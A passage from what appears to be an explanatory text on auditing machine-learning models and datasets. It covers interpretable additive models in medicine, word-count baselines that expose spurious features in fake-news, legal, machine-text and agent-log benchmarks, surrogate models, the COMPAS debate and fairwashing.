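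Deleting the asthma curve probably doesn't go far enough. In the edited model, asthma has no effect on predicted risk, while Caruana and colleagues say that asthma patients are at much higher risk if they don't go to hospital. The curve could be redrawn to show a higher risk, but somebody has to decide how high, and the records contain no asthma patients treated at home. The right height also depends on why asthma patients did so well. According to the North Carolina Medical Journal's introduction to a 2024 interview with Caruana, earlier research offered a second explanation, that people with asthma were more likely to seek care as soon as they noticed symptoms of pneumonia. If that is part of the reason, they would keep some of their advantage when treated at home.

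Comparing test scores won't show whether an edit has made the model safer. The test patients with asthma also had intensive care, so an edit that makes the model safer will usually lower its accuracy on the test data.

Caruana advises against removing the asthma input before training, because other inputs can take over its effect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have asthma, and 80 of those 100 wheeze, compared with 90 of the other 900. As before, 5% of asthma patients and 12% of the others die, whether or not they wheeze. Overall, 8.7% of wheezing patients die, compared with 11.8% of the rest. Without the asthma input, the model will therefore learn to predict a lower risk for wheezing patients, and its predictions will still be too low for most asthma patients. If the developer includes asthma in training, the wheezing curve comes out flat, and deleting the asthma curve afterwards removes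 the whole effect.

Deleting the asthma curve may not remove all of the asthma effect, because training could leave part of it in the curve of a related input. One of the 46 inputs is the number of diseases a patient has, and the 1997 paper lists asthma among the ten diseases counted. To find inputs that might carry the effect, an auditor can train the model once with the asthma input and once without it, and see which curves change.

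Pairwise terms can also hide a spurious effect. A model could lower asthma patients' scores by 0.5 through the asthma curve, or through a heat map for asthma and age that subtracts 0.5 for them at every age. The predictions would be identical, but in the second case the asthma curve would be flat, leaving nothing on it to delete. *NODE-GAM* (Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg, 2021) addresses this with purification, which moves as much of each pair's effect as possible into the single-feature curves. An auditor should purify the model before editing it, then check any remaining pairwise terms that involve asthma.

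### Jumps in the curves

Caruana has since worked with Ben Lengerich and others on similar models of intensive care, COVID-19 and severe complications in childbirth. He says his group finds flaws every time it applies readable models to a new dataset, and he considers treatment effects ubiquitous in medical data. He advises readers to be suspicious of jumps at round numbers, which he says almost always come from human decisions or policies rather than biology.

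*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) gives a convincing example from a model of deaths in intensive care. One input measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. The predicted risk drops sharply at 332, the average value. Doctors usually don't take this measurement in healthier patients, and the missing values had been replaced with the average. The model therefore predicts too low a risk for a sick patient who really measures 332. Coding missing values separately would fix this.

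The EBM showed the drop, but a model built from splines, which are smooth curves, did not. The spline couldn't fall that abruptly, so its shape was distorted between 300 and 600, and it underestimated the risk throughout that range.

Chang and colleagues' other example is less certain. In the EBM, the risk of death dips when systolic blood pressure passes about 175, 200 and 225. They suggest this happens because doctors start more aggressive treatment at these thresholds. But when they gave the same patients artificial outcomes based on a smooth blood pressure curve, the tree-based models still showed a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. No treatment threshold affected those outcomes, so the dips in the real data may come partly from the fitting method. An auditor who finds such a jump should ask doctors whether they treat patients differently at that point, or look for it in data from another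 hospital.

### Equally accurate models with different curves

The choice of fitting method can also change what an audit finds about race. Chang and colleagues trained several kinds of additive model on the Broward County records used in the debate about COMPAS. Three of them had AUCs between 0.743 and 0.745, a smaller difference than each model's variation between runs. Of these, the spline model showed a strong effect of race, and the usual EBM, which adds trees for each input in turn, showed a clear one. Race had almost no effect in a version of the EBM that always adds the next tree to whichever input reduces the error most.

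Removing race from the usual EBM increased its overall error by only 0.1%, which suggests that other inputs carry much of the same information. A flat curve for race therefore doesn't show that race made no difference, just as its absence from the rule lists didn't. For this kind of audit, Chang and colleagues recommend models that spread effects over many inputs, because these models make such patterns easier to notice.

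Accuracy is also a poor guide to which curves are right. To test this, the researchers trained five kinds of additive model on real records and used each one to generate artificial outcomes for the same patients, which gave them five datasets with known curves. They then fitted each kind of model to all five datasets and scored how closely it recovered the known curves, from 0 for the worst method to 100 for the best. The spline model and the EBM had nearly equal AUCs on the real pneumonia records (0.852 and 0.853), but on the artificial versions the spline's lowest score was 3.6 and the EBM's was 40. Even the best method's lowest score was 64, so an auditor has good reason to fit more than one kind of model and see which patterns appear in all of them.

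*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes a way to make individual curves more reliable. When a model has pairwise terms, no single plot shows an input's whole effect. In a model of bicycle rentals, for example, a reader needs one curve and seven heat maps to work out the effect of the hour. A plain additive model has only one curve for the hour, but that curve averages the morning and evening peaks of working days with the midday peak of days off. The paper's method draws two curves, one for working days and one for days off. Its models were about as accurate overall as those with pairwise terms, and for most inputs they kept the same structure when trained on different samples.

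*Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to compute confidence intervals for each curve without the many repeated fits that EBMs otherwise need. During training, the method keeps a moving average of the trees instead of a sum, which makes the fitted curves converge to a form with known statistical properties. The intervals can help an auditor dismiss a bump based on only a few patients. They wouldn't have helped an auditor catch the asthma problem, because the lower death rate was a real pattern in the hospital records, and with enough patients the interval around it would be narrow.

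## Auditing text data with linear models

The pneumonia model had 46 inputs, so a reader could look at every curve. A linear classifier for text may have 50,000 inputs, most of them words or pairs of words that few documents contain. Auditors of text data therefore rely less on reading weights and more on comparing scores. They train the same simple classifier repeatedly, hiding or changing part of the data each time, and see how much its score changes. They use the classifier to measure the data and needn't intend to deploy it.

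### Word counts as an instrument

The usual instrument is a logistic regression, or another linear classifier, on TF-IDF features. Each feature is a word or short phrase. Its value is higher if the document uses the term often and if few other documents use it. In the version that Verma used to audit a fake-news dataset, a term that occurs $\text{tf}$ times in a document, and at least once in $\text{df}$ of the $N$ training documents, gets the value

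$$(1 + \ln \text{tf}) \times \left(\ln \frac{1+N}{1+\text{df}} + 1\right).$$

The program then rescales each document so that long ones don't get larger values overall. With 27,177 training documents, a single mention of a word that appears in only five of them gets a value of 9.4 before rescaling, while one of a word that appears in half of them gets 1.7. The features capture word order only within short phrases.

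Linear models are useful for auditing because they are simple. Suppose a task is meant to require checking facts or comparing two sentences. If a classifier that only counts words gets nearly every label right, something easier must predict the labels. A large neural network with the same score might have solved the task properly, so its score would reveal much less about the data. Linear models are also quick to retrain. Verma fitted 20 versions in about twelve minutes on one ordinary processor. To check that the procedure wasn't leaking labels, Verma shuffled the labels at random and retrained, which gave an AUC of 0.497, about what guessing would give.

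### Hypothesis-only baselines

This kind of audit became well known in 2018 through work on natural language inference. The task is to read two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. This should be impossible without the premise. But in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it got 67.0% right on SNLI, a large dataset. Always choosing the most common label would have got 34.3%. A logistic regression did about as well as their classifier.

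The clues came from the people who wrote the hypotheses. Crowd workers saw a photo caption and had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Many seem to have written whatever was quickest. To contradict a caption about an activity, they wrote that the person was sleeping. "Nobody" and "no" also pointed to contradiction, and so did "cat", probably because many of the photos showed dogs.

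A partial-input baseline is a classifier that is given only part of the input. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018), a neural network given only the hypotheses did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. Not all of the clues it used were spurious. One dataset asks whether statements such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient" are true. A model can get both right without the premise if it has learned that experts are sentient and campaigns are not, which is also true outside the dataset. In another dataset, the false hypotheses were often ungrammatical because a program had made them by swapping in unsuitable words. That clue would disappear if people wrote the sentences. A high score on partial input therefore shows that the classifier can do without the rest of the input,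 but someone still has to find out which clues it uses.

A low score from a model that sees only part of the input doesn't show that the data are free of spurious features. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) made a version of SNLI with a code word in each premise and hypothesis. Codes A and B together meant entailment, A and F meant contradiction, and A and D meant neither. The label could always be predicted from the two codes together, but not from either sentence alone. They also found combinations like this in the real data. A neural network scored 70.1% on the hypotheses alone and 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the premise, equivalent to solving 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. One of these was "The young boy is crying" with the noun "camera". In similar training examples, the premise described children smiling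 at a camera, so crying contradicted it.

### Eight tests

Auditors have since added other tests to the partial-input baseline.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Train on metadata alone, such as a subject field | A high score means a model can predict the labels without the text | Whether the text has the same problem |
| Train on part of the input | A high score means most examples don't need the rest | Whether the clues are spurious; after a low score, whether others exist |
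| Inspect the largest weights | Which words the model relies on most | Whether those words will mislead, and how much the small weights add up to |
| Delete the top K words and retrain | A small drop means other words carry much of the same information | Whether that information is core or spurious |
| Train only on suspect features | A high score means they are enough to predict the labels | Whether a model with all the features relies on them |
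| Remove suspect features at test time | A drop means the trained model relies on them | If there is no drop, whether near-copies have the same effect |
| Remove suspect features before training | A small drop means a model can do without them | Whether the features it uses instead are any better |
| Train on some sources or topics and test on others | A drop means that some of what the model learned doesn't carry over | Which features failed, and what other shifts would do |

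The tests can disagree, so one alone may mislead. In the earlier example, the sports and business stories contain the source tag twice, and each copy has a weight of 2.3. Suppose the auditor suspects only one copy. A classifier trained on that copy alone scores 99%. But removing it at test time changes no predictions, because the other copy's weight is still larger than the core cue's 1.4. Retraining without the suspected copy changes nothing either. An auditor who ran only the two removal tests would think the tag was harmless.

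Deleting examples instead of features can create new spurious correlations. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if someone deletes every example labeled "contradiction" that contains "no", the word will then predict the other two labels.

### A fake-news corpus

Verma's audit used most of these tests on a popular corpus of 21,417 real news articles and 23,481 fake ones. Classifiers trained on this corpus routinely score above 0.98. But all the real articles came from Reuters and all the fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged, so a rule that identifies the publisher would fit the data as well as one that identifies fake news.

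Verma got the most extreme result from metadata. A classifier trained on the subject field alone had an F1 score of 1.000, because every real article has the subject "politicsNews" or "worldnews" and every fake one has one of six other subjects. If a study includes this field among its inputs, its results don't show whether a classifier can identify fake articles from their text.

Verma found two other leaks. The agency's name appears in 99.2% of the real articles, usually in the opening line, and in 0.04% of the fake ones. The corpus also contains 6,251 duplicates, so after a random split, 19.4% of the test articles appeared word for word in the training set. Removing the name and the duplicates lowered the F1 of a logistic regression from 0.9935 to 0.9814. In the summary, Verma attributes this drop to removing all three leaks, but the model that scored 0.9935 already lacked the subject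 field, so the 1.2-point drop comes from the other two.

Removing the name alone lowered the score by only half a point. Removing the source tag from the sports and business stories lowered it far more, because only one weaker cue was left. In the real corpus, hundreds of other words also distinguish Reuters from the other publishers.

Verma then deleted the words with the largest weights. The F1 was 0.976 without the top ten, 0.960 without the top 100 and 0.926 without the top 1,000. Other results also suggest that the information is spread widely. A model trained on 543 articles, 2% of the training set, reached 0.933, and a model given only the headlines reached 0.927. Cutting the vocabulary from 50,000 terms to 5,000 slightly improved the score.

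The deleted words did matter, since removing the top 1,000 lowered the F1 to 0.926, about four times as far from a perfect score as before. Verma seems to have ranked the words only once. After the first deletions, the classifier may have relied on words that overlapped with the deleted ones, so ranking again after each round would probably lower the score faster. Still, a short list of giveaway words can't explain the classifier's performance, because the score stayed this high without the 1,000 strongest words.

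Deleting words can't show whether the remaining ones reflect house style or something that distinguishes fake news everywhere, such as a sensational tone. Verma had to change the test articles to find out.

### New topics and a larger model

Verma made two harder splits of the cleaned corpus. The first separated articles by subject, with real articles about politics in the training set and real articles about world news in the test set. The second used earlier articles for training and later ones for testing. Verma compared the best of four linear classifiers with DistilBERT, a neural language model with about 66 million parameters. The adjusted F1 in the table is calculated with the same share of fake articles as in the random split.

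| Test articles | Model | F1 | Adjusted F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Linear | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.9995 |
| Random split | DistilBERT | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.0000 |
| New subjects | Linear | 0.807 | 0.943 | 0.9872 |
| New subjects | DistilBERT | 0.259 | 0.689 | 0.9654 |
| Later dates | Linear | 0.977 | 0.991 | 0.9993 |
| Later dates | DistilBERT | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.0000 |

The linear model's F1 fell to 0.807 on new subjects mostly because only 12% of those articles were fake, compared with 46% in the random split. The test set had about 1,310 fake articles and 9,710 real ones. The model caught 95% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 5.5% of the real articles, or about 1,250 correct flags and 530 false ones. If the same fakes had made up 46% of the test set, there would have been about 1,530 real articles and 84 false flags, and the F1 would have been 0.94.

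But the adjusted score understates the remaining loss. The model wrongly flagged only 0.6% of real articles in the random split, and that rate was almost ten times as high on new subjects.

Verma measures the loss by average precision, which averages the share of correct flags over successive cut-offs in the model's ranking of the articles. It fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475. Average precision depends partly on the share of fakes, since even a random ranking has an average precision equal to that share, so Verma isn't quite right to treat the drop as purely a loss of ranking ability. But the AUC, which doesn't depend on that share, also fell. The chance that the model ranks a random real article as more suspicious than a random fake one rose from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 80. So the model did get worse at telling real articles from fakes, though it still did so well.

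The split by date barely affected either model after adjustment. House style presumably changed little over the roughly two years that most of the articles cover. Testing on later data, which people often recommend as a more realistic check, would have missed the problem completely here.

DistilBERT did better than the linear model on the random split but much worse on new subjects, where it labelled 77% of the real articles fake. A better threshold would have raised its F1 there from 0.26 to 0.80, but it also ranked the articles less accurately than the linear model did. Verma trained it five times with different random seeds, and its average precision on new subjects was below the linear model's every time. A developer would have had no warning of this, because the validation articles came from the same subjects as the training set, and DistilBERT's F1 on them was 0.9995.

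Verma concludes that a more powerful model exploits the shortcut more efficiently instead of avoiding it. This is plausible, but it rests on one neural network. Among the linear models, a higher score on the random split didn't come with a larger drop on new subjects. The logistic regression scored lower than the best linear model both on the random split (0.981) and on new subjects (0.700).

The articles given to DistilBERT also kept the punctuation and numbers that Verma had removed for the linear models. Verma argues that this extra information favoured DistilBERT and so can't explain why it did worse on new subjects. But punctuation is part of a publisher's style, so it may have given DistilBERT more spurious features to learn.

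Finally, Verma tested the classifiers on LIAR, a collection of political statements rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. On 1,267 statements, their AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, close to guessing. None of the classifiers was more accurate than labelling every statement true, which would have been right 56% of the time. A score of 0.99 on the original corpus therefore doesn't show that a classifier can judge whether a claim is true. Verma calls this the decisive test, but LIAR differs from the original corpus in several ways, including length. Its statements average 18 words, compared with 415 for the articles, so the classifiers might do better on full articles from unfamiliar publishers.

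### Employment tribunal judgments

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) audits models that predict who wins at the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears claims such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages. Predictions are most useful before the hearing, but researchers can rarely get documents from that stage. They instead use the published judgments, which judges write after deciding the case.

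The dataset has 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. For each claim, the models received a short description, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts of about 80 words. Language models wrote both from the judgment. They were told to leave the outcome out of the summaries, but law students who reviewed the 1,128 test claims found that the text revealed it in 289 of them. Most of the models did better on these claims than on the rest.

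The main linear model used the 5,000 most frequent three-word phrases to predict a win, a loss or another outcome, such as an order for more evidence. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, was 62.27 out of 100. PhD students who specialised in employment law scored about 51 with the same information.

Watson and colleagues gave the language model DeepSeek the 5,000 phrases without their weights and asked which plausibly disclosed the outcome. It flagged 200, including "respondents failed to" and "sought to amend", and the researchers used those 200 for three further tests.

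| Phrases in training | Phrases at test time | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | All 5,000 | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 flagged | Only the 200 flagged | 56.07 |
| All 5,000 | Without the flagged ones | 60.85 |
| Without the flagged ones | Without the flagged ones | 61.62 |

Watson and colleagues conclude that the leaking phrases are almost enough on their own to make the predictions, that the ordinary model relies on them, and that a retrained model can use legitimate information instead.

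The first conclusion is the best supported. Always predicting a loss would score only about 22, so the 200 phrases provide most of the full model's advantage over that baseline. But the researchers don't report how well 200 other phrases of similar frequency would do, so it's hard to tell how unusual this result is.

The other two conclusions depend on small differences. A change of 1.42 points is roughly 16 of the 1,128 test claims, and a change of 0.65 is about seven. Watson and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and several claims often come from the same judgment, which makes chance differences larger. The model may hardly rely on the flagged phrases, or it may rely on them heavily but be able to use near-copies instead, since neighbouring three-word phrases share two words.

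### Which phrases leak?

All three tests also depend on DeepSeek having flagged the right phrases. A law professor and a PhD candidate checked a sample of 30 phrases, of which DeepSeek had labeled ten as explicit leaks, ten as implicit leaks and ten as harmless. They agreed with each other on whether a phrase leaked in 73% of cases. DeepSeek agreed with the PhD candidate in 67% of cases and with the professor in 53%, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing.

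Some of the disagreement is unavoidable, because a three-word phrase can disclose the outcome in one sentence and not in another. But some flags look wrong. For example, the flagged phrase "unauthorised deduction from" strongly predicted a win, but it probably comes from "unauthorised deduction from wages", a type of claim, which a claimant would know before the hearing. If such claims win more often than others, the phrase is a core feature. Wrong flags like this inflate the score of the model that uses only flagged phrases, since some of its information is legitimate.

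Missed leaks are a more serious problem, because they inflate the score of the retrained model. Watson and colleagues argue that the tests need a list that covers most of the strong clues, even if it is imprecise. But their sample can't show whether it does, because it includes only ten of the 4,800 phrases that DeepSeek didn't flag. One leak among those ten would suggest about 480 among all the unflagged phrases, more than twice as many as DeepSeek flagged. Even if none of the ten was a leak, the true share of leaks among the unflagged phrases could easily be 10% or 20%. A useful further check would be to score the retrained model on only the 839 test claims in which the law students saw no leak.

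Deleting phrases also can't remove bias in the judge's choice of facts. A judge who has decided that a dismissal was fair may describe the employee's misconduct at length, and a summary of the judgment will probably do the same, even if it contains no suspicious phrases.

### Opposite conclusions from a small drop

In both audits, removing the obvious leaks barely changed the score, but the researchers drew different conclusions. Verma's fake-news classifier lost 1.2 points, and Verma concluded that it was still using a shortcut, one too diffuse to delete. Watson and colleagues' classifier lost 0.65 points, and they concluded that it was mostly using legitimate information. A small drop shows only that the remaining inputs predict the label nearly as well, whether through a shortcut or through legitimate information.

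The results on the new subjects and on LIAR separately support Verma's conclusion. The equivalent test for the tribunal would use documents written before the hearing. Watson and colleagues mention an earlier study of the European Court of Human Rights in which models performed worse when given such documents instead of summaries of judgments. They note that part of the drop may be due to relevant facts missing from the earlier documents. For the tribunal, removing the 200 phrases clearly reduces performance only slightly, but it is unclear whether this removes most of the leakage.

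### Line breaks in machine-written text

In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) audited ten collections of scientific writing used for detecting machine-written text, each with some documents by people and some by language models. They trained a logistic regression on 27 surface features, such as average word length and the rates of commas, digits and line breaks. The features did not identify which words a document contained, but the model's macro-F1 was still between 0.833 and 0.997. On three collections of abstracts from the preprint site arXiv, it scored at least 0.951, while the best of three standard detectors scored 0.868.

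The main clue in those three collections was formatting. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, with lines typically 76 characters long, whereas the language models mostly returned one unbroken block. In one collection, a rule that checked only for a double space was right 99% of the time. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave every document the same formatting, the logistic regression's score fell by 0.20 to 0.27 on the arXiv collections and by less than 0.03 on the other seven. In some of those seven, the strongest clue was average word length, which the researchers regard as a genuine difference between human and machine writing, though it may not hold for newer language models.

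They then tested whether removing the formatting helped on other data. RoBERTa, a neural language model, scored at least 0.995 on the arXiv collections after training on the original files. On four collections without the formatting clue, it scored 0.333, the same as if it had given every document the same label. After training on the reformatted files, it scored about 0.22 lower on the arXiv collections but averaged 0.652 on the other four. An auditor should hope to see this combination after removing a spurious feature. The removal worked so well here because a program can change a document's line breaks without changing its words, whereas nobody can remove the house style of Reuters that way.

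### Finding an AI agent's mistake

Similar problems affect benchmarks for finding the mistake in an AI agent's log of its actions. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied a benchmark whose designers created the mistakes by inserting an extra instruction at one step. Recognising such a mistake should require comparing steps. For example, an agent might say that a book is ready to be put away when an earlier step shows that it never found the book. But a logistic regression that scored each step separately, using only the words in that step, picked the faulty step in all 311 logs from one agent. The language model GPT-4.1, which read the whole log, was right 58.8% of the time. Deleting telltale phrases such as "repetitive loop" lowered the logistic regression's accuracy only to 98.4%, so this clue, too, was spread across many words.

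Xu and Gao used a second benchmark to compare inserted mistakes with natural ones, which agents had made on their own. A similar word-counting classifier found 65.7% of the inserted mistakes but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the inserted mistakes and 54.5% of the natural ones. This suggests that the classifier had mainly learned to recognise inserted text, although the two kinds of mistake also came from different kinds of task. Within the one kind of task that had plenty of natural mistakes, the classifier's gap shrank from 46 points to 12.5, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

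A step's position can be a clue to its label even without its text. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that, in the data studied, a rule that always blamed the last step was right between 67% and 96% of the time. In most of these failures the agent gave up, and the labelling convention placed the mistake at that point. When the researchers kept only failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replaying the run, the rule did little better than chance.

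## Whether a simple model's findings hold for a complex one

Developers often check their data with a logistic regression and then deploy a neural network trained on the same data. If the logistic regression relies on a spurious feature, the network may too, but the regression's coefficients don't show whether it does. Sometimes the network does worse than the logistic regression, as DistilBERT did when the fake-news articles covered new subjects.

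### When the inference works

A neural network will rely on a spurious feature found by a simple model only if it can extract the feature from its input, its training favours that feature, and no easier cue does the same job. Suppose a logistic regression detects machine-written abstracts by counting line breaks. A network can't use line breaks if its software strips them out first. Even a network that receives them may not rely on them if every machine-written abstract opens with the same phrase and the logistic regression's inputs didn't include that phrase.

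In Chicago, a simple model relied on features that the deployed one reportedly did not use. The police department released data behind a score for a person's risk of involvement in a shooting. The data contain 16 features, but the department says its model used only eight, which did not include race or sex. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) trained an additive model on all 16 to predict what actually happened, and it gave weight to the other eight as well. An auditor who saw only this model might have accused the police of using those other features.

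A simple model can also miss a spurious feature that a complex one uses. For example, a logistic regression misses the red and blue stickers that two hospitals used in opposite ways, but a network could rely on them. Similarly, Watson and colleagues' tribunal model based on single words did no better on claims whose text revealed the outcome, although most of their other models did better.

### Copying the black box

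An auditor can get closer to the network by training a surrogate model on its predictions and measuring how well the two agree. For yes-or-no predictions the usual measure is fidelity, the share of $n$ cases on which the surrogate $e$ gives the same answer as the black box $b$:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[e(x_i) = b(x_i)].$$

For numerical scores, auditors can use R² instead. If the agreement is high, they read the surrogate.

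Surrogates can match a black box very closely. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) built 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra then wrote a surrogate for each one, using only the answers to its own queries. The average R² was 0.976, and by model type it ranged from 0.995 for logistic regressions to 0.941 for neural networks. But the typical surrogate had 128 terms, a lot to read. An analyst's surrogates with 42 terms had an average R² of 0.959.

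A surrogate can also do well on average and still be seriously wrong about a small group. In some of these models, Liu and Yang had lowered the predicted log-odds by 1 for a subgroup of patients. If the log-odds have a variance of 1.5 and the subgroup contains 8% of patients, a surrogate that missed the change completely but was otherwise perfect would still have an R² of about 0.95 ($1 - 0.08 \times 0.92/1.5$).

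Even if two models make the same predictions, they may use different features. Suppose a bank's black box approves applicants who have been in their job for at least five years, and an auditor's surrogate approves applicants aged 30 or over. If every applicant in the data meets both conditions or neither, the two models will agree on all of them.

| Age | Years in job | Black box | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
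| 24 | 1 | refuse | refuse |
| 27 | 3 | refuse | refuse |
| 29 | 4 | refuse | refuse |
| 33 | 6 | approve | approve |
| 41 | 5 | approve | approve |
| 58 | 20 | approve | approve |

The surrogate's fidelity is 100%, yet it wrongly suggests that the bank discriminates by age. An applicant of 45 with one year in the job would reveal the error, because the black box refuses her and the surrogate approves her. Adding a thousand more applicants like those already in the sample would not. An auditor who can query the black box can invent an applicant like her, but one who has only a file of past decisions can't find the error unless the file contains such an applicant.

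### ProPublica's model of COMPAS

ProPublica had only a file of past COMPAS scores. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* fits a logistic regression to the scores of 6,172 defendants in Broward County to predict whether COMPAS rated a defendant as medium or high risk. The inputs are race, sex, age group, number of prior offences, whether the charge was a misdemeanour, and whether the defendant reoffended within two years. The coefficient for black defendants, compared with white ones, is 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a medium or high score by 1.61.

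ProPublica reported that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. Its model's coefficients give that figure for one kind of defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 who has no prior offences, faces a felony charge and doesn't reoffend. His chance of a higher score is 18% if he is white and 26% if he is black. If he has five prior offences, his chance is 45% if he is white and 57% if he is black, so the black defendant is only 26% more likely to get a higher score.

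Race is not among the 137 questions behind COMPAS, as ProPublica also reported, so the coefficient can't mean that the formula contains race. The coefficient might reflect questions that different racial groups tend to answer differently, such as whether a parent has been in jail. It might also come from a poor fit, which is the main criticism in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018).

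Researchers tried to reconstruct how COMPAS depends on age from the lowest score at each age. According to the company's guide, the score is a weighted sum, so the lowest scores should lie on a straight line, but they lie on a bent one. Each extra year lowers the general score by about 0.056 up to age 33, but by only 0.021 after 50. This reconstruction assumes that nearly every age includes somebody with the lowest possible value on everything else, which the researchers could only partly check.

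Rudin and colleagues say that ProPublica assumed a straight-line effect of age. The table ProPublica published uses three age groups instead, but this causes a similar problem. On the reconstructed curve, a 26-year-old scores 0.74 points higher than a 44-year-old with the same record, and ProPublica's model puts them in the same age group. Black defendants in these data are younger on average, so the coefficient for race could include part of the effect of age.

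The researchers then subtracted the age curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error of their best model only from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once we account for age and criminal history.

But a weak dependence could still matter. If race divided the defendants into two equal groups, an improvement of that size would imply a gap of at least 0.24 points between them, about the same as the effect of being four years younger for someone under 33. The researchers also lacked the answers to the 22 questions on work, education and drug use, and those answers could account for a racial gap without any direct use of race.

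Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, had called ProPublica's regression misspecified, and it repeats the charge in its *Response to ProPublica*. ProPublica replied that it wanted to know whether black defendants got higher scores than white defendants with similar characteristics, not to reconstruct the COMPAS formula. It found that they did. Rudin has suggested calling models like this "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. ProPublica's claim is reasonable if we read it as a summary, though the regression's broad age groups weaken it.

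ProPublica's best-known finding doesn't depend on the regression. Among defendants who didn't reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 805 of 1,795 black defendants (45%) as higher risk, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). Rudin and colleagues respond that a model based on age alone would be just as unfair by this measure. That may be true, but it concerns the cause of the gap rather than its existence.

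Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) acknowledge in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, a later reply to critics, that they could find the flaws in ProPublica's analysis only because ProPublica had published its data and code. The company behind COMPAS responded on age that the equation in its guide was an informal description.

### Comparing scores with outcomes

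Tan and colleagues designed Distill-and-Compare for auditors who can't query the black box. They train one additive model to predict the black box's scores and another, on the same people and inputs, to predict the actual outcomes. Then they subtract one model's curves from the other's. If the curve for the scores is higher at some age, the black box seems to assign people of that age more risk than the outcomes justify. Because both models are the same kind, any distortion they introduce should affect both sets of curves and partly cancel.

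They first tried the method on scores whose workings they knew. One published formula for predicting whether a person stopped by New York police has a weapon gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. The model of these scores recovered all three numbers and gave every other feature zero. The model of the Chicago scores gave weight to the eight features the police say they used and none to the other eight.

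On COMPAS, the two models gave similar results for prior offences. Compared with the outcomes, the scores overstated the risk for black defendants and for women, and understated it for white defendants and for men. The researchers warn that the outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination.

These results are much less reliable than the ones for Chicago, because the copy imitates COMPAS poorly. Its typical error was about 2 points on COMPAS's scale of 1 to 10, and a random forest did no better. Training on 3,000 more defendants reduced the error only from 2.00 to 1.98, so too little training data was probably not the main problem.

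Tan and colleagues also devised a test for missing inputs. If the black box uses a missing feature that helps predict the outcome, the model of the scores and the model of the outcomes should tend to make their largest errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three datasets.

The missing inputs may explain a disagreement about the youngest defendants. In Tan and colleagues' model, COMPAS gives people aged 18 and 19 a low risk, while Rudin and colleagues' curve is highest at those ages, though both used scores from Broward County. Rudin and colleagues think that an additive model is probably the right form for COMPAS, but that a model fitted to these data may use age to compensate for missing survey answers. The findings on race and sex may be unreliable for the same reason.

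The method was more useful on data from Lending Club, a company that rates loans between individuals, where it found a discrepancy that an audit of only race and sex would have missed. Having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the housing crisis, than in later years. This pattern was much weaker in the company's scores, possibly because the company was slow to update its model.

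### Surrogates that hide unfairness

If several surrogates match a black box about equally well, a company can show an auditor the most flattering one. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with a random forest trained on census data. The forest predicted a high income for men and women at rates that differed by 13 percentage points. A short rule list agreed with 91% of the forest's predictions but had a gap of only 6 points. On the Broward County data, the gap between racial groups was 17 points for the black box and 8 for the surrogate, although the surrogate matched only 75% of the black box's predictions.

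Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, got closer matches with logistic regressions. Their surrogates had less than half the unfairness of the black boxes, with fidelity above 81% on the Broward County data and above 90% on three other datasets. Surrogates fitted without any fairness condition matched the black boxes only slightly better. The misleading surrogates matched about as well on people not used to fit them, so checking fidelity on new cases would not show that they mislead.

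An auditor can compare a surrogate's fidelity between groups, because a misleading surrogate may match the black box less closely for one group than for another. But *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that every imperfect surrogate has some differences of this kind, so this check can't rule out manipulation.

It is safer to look at all the surrogates that fit well. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) measures a model's reliance on a feature by swapping that feature's values between cases and dividing the new error by the original error. It then bounds this ratio across all models of a given type whose error is low enough. In the bank example, some well-fitting surrogates would ignore age, which would give the auditor reason not to accuse the bank.

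### Testing the complex model itself

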